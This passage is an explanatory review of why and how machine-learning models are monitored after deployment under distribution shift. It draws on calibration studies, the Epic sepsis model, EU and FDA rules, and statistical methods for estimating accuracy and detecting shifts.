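*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found differences between developers when it tested models on questions with the relevant evidence either easy to find or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9% when the evidence was easy to find, compared with 98.4% and 81.4% when it was buried. Because burying the evidence barely changed the model's accuracy, its overconfidence came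 mostly from the model itself and not from the shift. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

Few of these studies test language models on data that differ from the data used for calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) did so by fitting a calibration method on mathematics problems in one group of languages and testing it on problems in another. The method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities, but its statistical guarantee does not hold when the data shift.

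*CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. The improvement in calibration carried over at least partly to two sets of questions on other subjects, science and general knowledge, though gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

Unsolved research problems are a harder test. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 apparently unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chances for each. Removing unclear problems and those already solved left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse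 than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. A list of problems with high estimates will include many whose chances the model overestimated and leave out those it underestimated. The model might appear less overconfident on conjectures that someone else picked.

The estimates still helped to rank the problems. A solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. These rates are uncertain because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the problems that had the highest estimates.

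## Why do these findings lead to monitoring after deployment?

The case for monitoring a model after deployment works by elimination. If developers can't rely on training to prevent a loss of accuracy, or on earlier tests and the model's own confidence to reveal it, someone has to look for errors while the model is in use. In steps, the argument is:

1. Deployment brings shifts that developers cannot all foresee.
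2. Training methods do not reliably remove the resulting loss of accuracy.
3. Tests before deployment cover only the shifts that someone thought to test.
4. The model's own confidence does not reliably reveal the loss.
5. So people have to look for errors while the model is in use.

Taori et al. and Ovadia et al. supplied much of the evidence about training and confidence, but neither group concluded that models should be monitored after deployment. Both papers end with calls for better methods and better evaluation.

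The people who conclude from these findings that models need monitoring after deployment work mostly on medical AI. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues argued that hospitals need teams to monitor and update their AI systems because shifts cause these systems to malfunction. The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a 2026 Stanford policy brief, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.

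Some machine learning researchers reason the same way. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) starts from distribution shift, the problem behind benchmarks such as WILDS, and proposes a way to monitor deployed models for deterioration. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes deployment as the start of "an ongoing process of monitoring and response".

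### How well the premises hold

Developers and hospitals can foresee many shifts, and a hospital can recheck the model when they happen. Finlayson and colleagues list changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Examples include a new scanner, a new version of the diagnostic codes, and a payment rule that leads doctors to record sepsis more often. It is harder to prepare for a new disease, or for a routine software update that alters the definition of a variable. Some shifts will therefore be surprises, but we can't infer from this how often they do serious harm. We can't infer it from the WILDS results either, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in performance.

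Training methods reduce some of the performance loss from distribution shift, especially when developers know which groups are at risk or can pretrain on varied data. But developers can't tell whether a method has worked under new conditions without data from those conditions, so they still need to check, even if the method worked on other shifts.

Tests before deployment have a similar limit, because models that score equally on familiar data can behave differently after a shift. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, adds that even strong results at other hospitals do not guarantee long-term safety, because equipment, guidelines and patients keep changing.

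However, a silent trial can test a model without a list of possible shifts. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running the model at a new site first without showing its output to clinicians. If staff compare the output with the eventual diagnoses, the trial covers every current difference between that hospital and the training hospitals, including those nobody has noticed. It can't cover changes that come after it ends, so the argument for continued monitoring is stronger for changes over time than for a move to a new hospital. Silent trials seem uncommon in research. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, notes that most of the articles did not address silent testing or prospective trials.

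The premise about confidence is well supported, since models usually became overconfident under large shifts and the standard corrections often failed.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. They show that a model can lose accuracy without anyone noticing, but whether someone should monitor it also depends on how much harm the errors would cause, whether people could find them in time to act, and whether another precaution would work better. A hospital has much more reason to check its sepsis alerts than a shop has to check its product recommendations, since the shop may reasonably accept slightly worse ones.

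### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The ROC-AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

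In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the tool's shortfall in accuracy on Epic's definition of sepsis, so distribution shift was probably not the main cause. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognize and when. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores the model produced after clinicians had acted.

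Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, totaling 922,754 cases, and found that the model's average performance was also poor, with a pooled ROC-AUC of 0.65. Since the average across hospitals was nearly as low as the result at Michigan, the main problem was probably how Epic had built and tested the model.

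The Michigan researchers found the problem by studying stored scores after the model was in wide use. A silent trial with a sound definition of sepsis could have found it before any clinician saw an alert. The case therefore supports local testing at least as much as it supports continuous monitoring.

Shift more plausibly explains what happened to the same model in April 2020. Between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The model raised 953 alerts a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 1,363 a day three weeks after them, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

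Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, attribute the extra alerts to a shift that altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The study of the 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy, so its conclusion is more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If healthier patients had stayed away and nothing else had changed, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%. Newly admitted patients who were seriously ill could account for the rest of the increase, and some of those alerts may have been correct. The patients clearly changed, but it is not known how much accuracy the model lost, if any.

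Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version at four health systems from the time each introduced it, over 227,091 hospital visits. It did better than the original at all four. The third column gives the alert threshold, out of 100, that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and the fourth gives the share of visits flagged at that threshold that involved sepsis.

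| Health system | ROC-AUC | Threshold | Flagged visits with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 38.9% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44.2% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 71.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60.3% |

Every site had fine-tuned the model on its own patients, so distribution shift is not the obvious explanation for these differences. The researchers think sepsis is harder to predict in patients with complex illnesses and when it begins later in a hospital stay, as it more often did at Michigan and Oregon. If so, the ROC-AUC would differ between sites even without distribution shift.

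The results still show why hospitals need their own measurements. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Alerts were also often wrong at every hospital, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one case that would begin within 12 hours.

Measuring a model in use is difficult because its alerts can change the outcomes. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted harm. When they succeed, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the study of Epic's second version, the definition of sepsis depended partly on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert could be counted as correct because it led a doctor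 to place those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, and found that conditions there affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded from the study that the technology was not yet working well in practice.

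Distribution shift may have contributed if conditions in the clinics made the photographs unlike those used in training. But observation and interviews can't measure how much a shift reduced accuracy, and a system can disrupt nurses' work without any shift. A monitoring system that tracked only the model's inputs and outputs could miss such disruption. Beede, quoted in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, recommended evaluating such systems in real clinics before deploying them widely.

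### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring or credit decisions and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under Article 72, providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. According to Recital 155, the purpose is for providers to be able to learn from how people use their systems and correct problems in time.

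The EU AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, but it did postpone the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. On a plain reading, Article 72 already applies formally but will have little practical effect until those dates.

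The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

An exemption for older systems leaves a larger gap. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act will generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But distribution shift often harms a model because the world changes while the model stays the same. The Act may therefore never require a private company to monitor an old, unchanged model, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, may do so.

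In the United States, manufacturers of medical AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA that describes how they may modify a model and how they will test the modifications. If the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. According to *SMART*, a paper on documenting clinical AI, the FDA also tells manufacturers in its guidance on these plans to document the modifications. Such a plan makes it easier to update a model after a shift, but someone still has to notice the shift.

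In 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how devices perform in use. It wrote that systematic monitoring is increasingly recognized as relevant to safe use, and asked what companies measure, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond when performance declines. It also stated that the request is neither guidance nor a change of policy. In *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the law firm Fenwick sees the FDA moving towards recommendations for a device's whole life cycle, including continuous monitoring.

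Few hospitals or companies seem to monitor their models voluntarily after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, reports that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely required.

### Objections

Monitoring for errors finds harm only after it has begun. The amount of harm depends on how far accuracy falls and how many predictions people check. The tumour network described earlier was wrong on 6.8% of patches at familiar hospitals and 29.7% at the fifth hospital. Suppose a pathologist checks a random sample of 50 answers and raises an alarm if nine or more are wrong. If the errors are independent, this would catch the drop about 98% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm if accuracy had not changed. But if the pathologist checks one answer in ten, the network will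 have classified 500 patches by the time 50 have been checked, and got about 150 wrong. To detect a smaller fall, from 93.2% to 90% accuracy, four times out of five, the pathologist would need to check more than 400 answers, even when accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A silent trial avoids the harm from problems that exist at launch, because nobody acts on the output. For later shifts, monitoring can only limit the harm, but that can still be very valuable. Michigan paused the alerts within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, whereas the study showing how many sepsis cases the model missed came out about three years after Epic released the model.

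Monitoring could also give companies an excuse to test less, since they could release a doubtful model and promise to watch it. This would be dangerous, because hospitals may come to depend on a model before its faults are found, as they did with the original Epic model. Advocates of monitoring propose it in addition to testing. Finlayson and colleagues recommend both local validation and monitoring, and the monitoring in Article 72 checks requirements that a system must already meet before sale. Whether companies would test less in practice depends on how strictly regulators enforce those requirements. Only 9% of registered tools have surveillance plans, so few companies can use monitoring as an excuse yet.

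Collecting data from the place where a model will be used may help more than monitoring it for failures. Labelled images from the new setting greatly improved both the tumour network's accuracy and the blood-cell classifiers' calibration. A hospital adopting a model should usually collect such data first. But the data describe the hospital at one time, and someone has to decide when to collect more. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, combined data collection with monitoring. Updating a model when monitoring detected a shift significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

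Restricting a model to conditions in which it works can prevent errors that monitoring would only record. Epic, for example, advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. But between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the model could give no usable warning for them. A restriction also works only if people know where the model fails and can recognize those conditions when they arise, which is easier with a missing blood test than with an unfamiliar disease.

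Monitoring is also expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that labelled data from deployed models are often scarce and costly. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes retesting medical devices at intervals that grow longer if their results stay stable. This would concentrate effort on new and unstable devices, but a device that had been stable for years could perform poorly for a long time before its next test. Hospitals could reduce that risk by also retesting whenever they change a scanner, a laboratory test or their records software.

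## What can monitoring detect, and can it measure accuracy without labels?

Monitoring can detect a change in a model's inputs or outputs without labels from the new data, but it can't reliably measure accuracy without them. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, and on some shifts their estimates are very close to the true accuracy. But each method relies on an assumption about the shift that unlabelled data can't confirm. Labelling a random sample of recent cases is the dependable way to measure accuracy, though it can be slow and expensive.

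### Testing for a change in the data

A two-sample test compares older examples with recent ones and calculates how likely a difference that large would be if both came from the same distribution. Images have too many pixels for such tests to work well on them directly, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a few numbers. Of the reductions they tried, the best overall was to use the classifier's own output probabilities for ten classes.

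For each class, they compared the old and new probabilities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z: |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of images to which the classifier gives a probability of at most z for that class. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so to keep the total risk below 5%, the researchers counted a shift as detected only if at least one class had a p-value below 0.05/10, or 0.005.

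They altered the test images of two small benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, in ten ways. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the test detected the shift.

| Size of the shift | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Medium | 14 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Large | 32 | 82 | 96 | 100 |

A large shift is thus easy to detect within a few hundred images, while a small one can escape notice even with 10,000.

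Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old and new data showed the same 100 objects from different angles. The test found a clear difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests also found a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further right. That shift did no noticeable harm either.

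Collecting more data makes such alarms more common. With 100 old and 100 new examples, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if the gap between the two cumulative distributions reaches about 0.19. With 10,000 of each, a gap of 0.02 is enough, and few models in use will go long without a change of that size.

The same shift can be harmless for one task and harmful for another. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around +2 and −2 with variance 1. When the share of the first class falls from 70% to 30%, the accuracy of the best classifier for the old proportions drops from 97.9% to 97.0%. If the centres are at +1 and −1 instead, the classes overlap more, and the same change lowers accuracy from 86.1% to 77.9%. Given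 enough data, a test on the inputs would detect both changes, but it would not show which one was harmful.

A harmful shift can also leave the inputs unchanged, as when the definition of sepsis changed. If the patients stay the same, so do the model's inputs and outputs, and no test on either can detect the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a shift reduces a model's accuracy. They train a second classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones, then have someone label the examples it most confidently identifies as new and check the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. But these examples may be harder than typical ones, so the method can overstate the loss of accuracy.

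### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the model's average confidence, which is usually too high under shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled held-out data from the training distribution.
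2. Find a threshold t such that the share of held-out examples with confidence below t equals that error rate.
3. Calculate the share of new, unlabelled examples with confidence below t. This is the estimated error rate on the new data.

Suppose a network classifies eight of ten held-out tissue patches correctly, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58. Its error rate is 20%, so ATC sets the threshold where exactly two of these values fall below it, for example at 0.70. On ten patches from a new hospital, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.59 and 0.55. Four are below 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Using the average confidence as the estimate would give 76%.

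Garg and colleagues got their best results by replacing confidence with the negative entropy of all the class probabilities, after temperature scaling. On ImageNet's natural shifts, their accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On the satellite images in WILDS, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points.

ATC did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. Its average error on four such datasets was between 6.6 and 18.3 points. ATC sets its confidence threshold on the old data, and the threshold works only if the share of new examples below it still matches the share of errors. When a network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subtype, those errors fall above the threshold and the two shares no longer match.

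### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. On shifts where accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data along a line, agreement followed almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

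A developer can therefore find a and b from agreement and apply them to a model's known accuracy on familiar data. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of familiar images and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 68%. The line through these two points has a ≈ 0.85 and b ≈ −0.25, so a network with 92% accuracy on familiar images should score about 83% on the new ones. In practice, a developer needs more pairs, but they can come from versions of one network saved during a single training run.

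The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of ALine-D, a refined version of this method, and of ATC. The R² column shows how closely agreement followed a line.

| Shift | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camera-trap photos, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

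Both methods did worse on the last two shifts, where no line fits well. Developers can calculate the R² of agreement without labels, so they would have some warning that the estimate was doubtful, which is an advantage over ATC. But the warning depends on the link between agreement and accuracy, which Baek and colleagues observed in experiments but did not prove. The agreement and accuracy lines did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests, and even for neural networks their slopes differed somewhat on one replication of CIFAR-10.

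### Why unlabelled data are not enough

No method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proved that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift leaves just one possible P(y|x). Anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier could also find the best one, so the two problems are equally hard.

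For example, say 20% of patients at a clinic have a disease, and a finding appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever the finding is present is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the finding has a 69% chance of having the disease, and a patient without the finding has a 3% chance.

Later, the finding appears in 50% of patients instead of 26%. Three explanations fit this observation equally well:

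- In label shift, the disease has become more common and now affects 50% of patients. The finding is as reliable as before within each group, so accuracy is still 90%.
- In covariate shift, more patients have the finding, but it means what it always did. The model is right for 69% of patients with the finding and 97% of those without it, so accuracy has fallen to 83%.
- In concept shift, the relation between the finding and the disease has changed, and accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

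More unlabelled patients would establish the 50% more precisely, but would not help anyone choose between the explanations. A method that gives the right answer for label shift must give the wrong one for covariate shift. The good results of ATC and ALine-D therefore show that their assumptions roughly hold for many benchmark shifts, but not that they will hold for the next shift.

### How often the estimates fail

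*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this kind on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their actual accuracies was above 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
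| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camera-trap photos | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour patches | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets, and agreement was effective on 20. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but nearly all failed on the worst groups. On the tumour patches, agreement tended to rank the better models lower.

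Yu and colleagues think spurious correlations explain the failures on the worst groups. For example, networks trained on CelebA tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method based on confidence counts these errors as correct. To check this explanation, the researchers tested five methods separately on each class of another dataset, where the groups had no strong spurious correlation, and the failures did not recur.

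Ranking models is a different task from monitoring one. A method could rank 30 models perfectly while overestimating the accuracy of each by 10 points, or rank them badly even with accurate estimates because the models hardly differ. A hospital therefore can't use the correlations to judge how far off an estimate for its own model would be. The correlations do show that a method's success on one type of shift poorly predicts its success on another.

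### Recognizing unfamiliar patients

A hospital might want a warning whenever a single patient is unlike those in the training data, rather than an accuracy estimate for a whole group. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's uncertainty can provide this warning. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of records, using 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 stays at other US hospitals. They left some groups out of training, such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy, and checked whether the models' predictions were less certain for those groups.

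Almost all the methods, including dropout sampling and ensembles, failed to detect unfamiliar groups of patients reliably. The only exception was newborns, whose records differ most from those of adults. For emergency admissions in the Boston data, uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying the unfamiliar patients. Predictions for these patients were also worse, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general.

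The researchers also multiplied one measurement at a time by up to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most models became more certain as the values became more implausible. In a simple logistic model, for example, a measurement that adds 1 to the log-odds of death adds 100 when it is multiplied by 100, which brings the predicted probability to almost exactly 100%. Simple models of the data's distribution, which don't predict deaths, recognized such values much better, though they also did poorly at recognizing most of the patient groups.

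Even a reliable warning of this kind would not always mean that the prediction is wrong. The records from Boston and from the other hospitals hardly overlapped, yet models trained on one set predicted deaths well in the other. A perfect detector of unfamiliar patients would have flagged nearly everyone in the second set, to little benefit.

### Checking a labelled sample

Labelling a random sample of recent cases avoids these problems, because it requires no assumption about the shift. The sample must come from all cases. If a hospital confirms the diagnosis only for patients the model flagged, it will learn how many alarms were false but not how many patients the model missed.

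Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the new one. To detect the change 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, an audit needs about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a fall from 90% to 85% accuracy, p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.15. The formula gives (0.494 + 0.301)²/0.0025, or about 250 cases. The auditors would expect 25 errors if accuracy had not changed, and would raise an alarm at about 34. Smaller falls are much more expensive to detect:

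| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 70 |
| 90% to 85% | 250 |
| 90% to 87.5% | 950 |
| 90% to 89% | 5,700 |

Errors accumulate while labels are being collected. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a week, checks the model's predictions for ten of them, and has to wait 12 weeks for each outcome. It needs 25 weeks to select 250 patients and another 12 for the last results. By then the model will have handled 3,700 patients, and if its accuracy has dropped by five percentage points, it will have made about 185 extra errors.

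Rare groups are even harder to monitor. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random sample must contain 12,500 people to include 250 from that group. The clinic would need fewer labels if it checked every patient in the group, but it would still wait more than two years for 250 to arrive. As on Waterbirds, a problem in so small a group would barely change overall accuracy. Auditing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With eight separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. Keeping the total risk at 5% requires about 440 cases per group.

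### Checking continually

The calculation for a single audit assumes one test with a sample size chosen in advance. A hospital that tests a new sample every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if accuracy never changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that people can check after every labelled case. It works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper bound U on the model's error rate on the original distribution, using labelled held-out data. The true rate exceeds U with probability at most δ_S.
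2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any time, is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase in errors that the user is willing to tolerate.

If the increase is within the tolerance, the test can raise a false alarm only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of ever raising one is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the test runs. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided the loss has a fixed maximum and the cases are independent. It also allows labels to arrive late or in batches.

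This protection makes the test slower. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 held-out cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With that gap, if a model's measured error rate is 10%, the lower bound must exceed 12.5% even with no tolerance. If the true rate rises to 15% and δ_T is 2.5%, an ordinary bound calculated only once would need almost 800 cases to pass 12.5% half the time, and a bound valid at all times would need more.

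In experiments on MNIST with a tolerance of 10 points, the test did not raise an alarm for several harmless corruptions. It consistently raised one when the digits had moved within the image, a change that people would hardly notice but that caused the network to make more errors.

A long period of good performance can delay an alarm, because the test uses the average error rate since deployment. If a model makes 10% errors on its first 1,000 labelled cases and 20% afterwards, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. One solution is to start a new test at every step and respond to the first alarm. This gives a weaker guarantee, that false alarms will be at least 1/δ cases apart on average, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests the current error rate.

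### Fewer labels, or none

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels that monitoring requires. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model. This depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the estimates, as the impossibility result would suggest.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many artificial ones from another model. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

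error on unlabelled cases, by artificial labels + (true error on labelled cases − error on the same cases, by artificial labels)

For example, if the error rate based on artificial labels is 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases and 9% on 100 labelled ones, and the true rate on those 100 is 14%, the estimate is 8 + (14 − 9) = 13%. The term in brackets corrects for mistakes in the artificial labels, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on how good those labels are, although better ones make the estimate more precise.

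In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the test. Each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, so the combined method reduced the delay from about 200 labels to 160. In a similar test on a language model, it reduced the delay from about 250 labels to 220. These reductions are useful but modest. The researchers also allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted a lower risk would have to wait longer for an alarm.

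Other recent monitors need no labels because they test only for a change in the data. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes such a test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on how each new score, such as a model's confidence, will rank among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method varies the bets because a gambler who always bets the same amount tends to lose money before a shift begins and may have little left when it does.

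A related problem is that, after a shift, new scores join the comparison group and make later ones look less unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by always comparing new scores with the same historical sample. *WATCH* (2025) reweights the scores to allow for covariate shift. These methods solve the problem of repeated testing, but an alarm still doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly interventions.

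### After an alarm

Withdrawing the model is the quickest response, and it makes sense if the alternative is better. A model whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85% may still be more accurate than the staff or older system that would replace it, so the hospital needs to know how accurate the replacement is on the same cases.

Retraining requires labelled data from the new conditions. The 250 cases from an audit might be enough to correct a model's confidence, which can require adjusting only one number, but that is a small set for retraining a large network. Cases used for retraining can't also be used to test the result independently, so the hospital has to label more. If the alarm came from a test on the inputs alone, the hospital should first check whether accuracy has fallen, because retraining for a harmless shift wastes effort and may introduce new errors.

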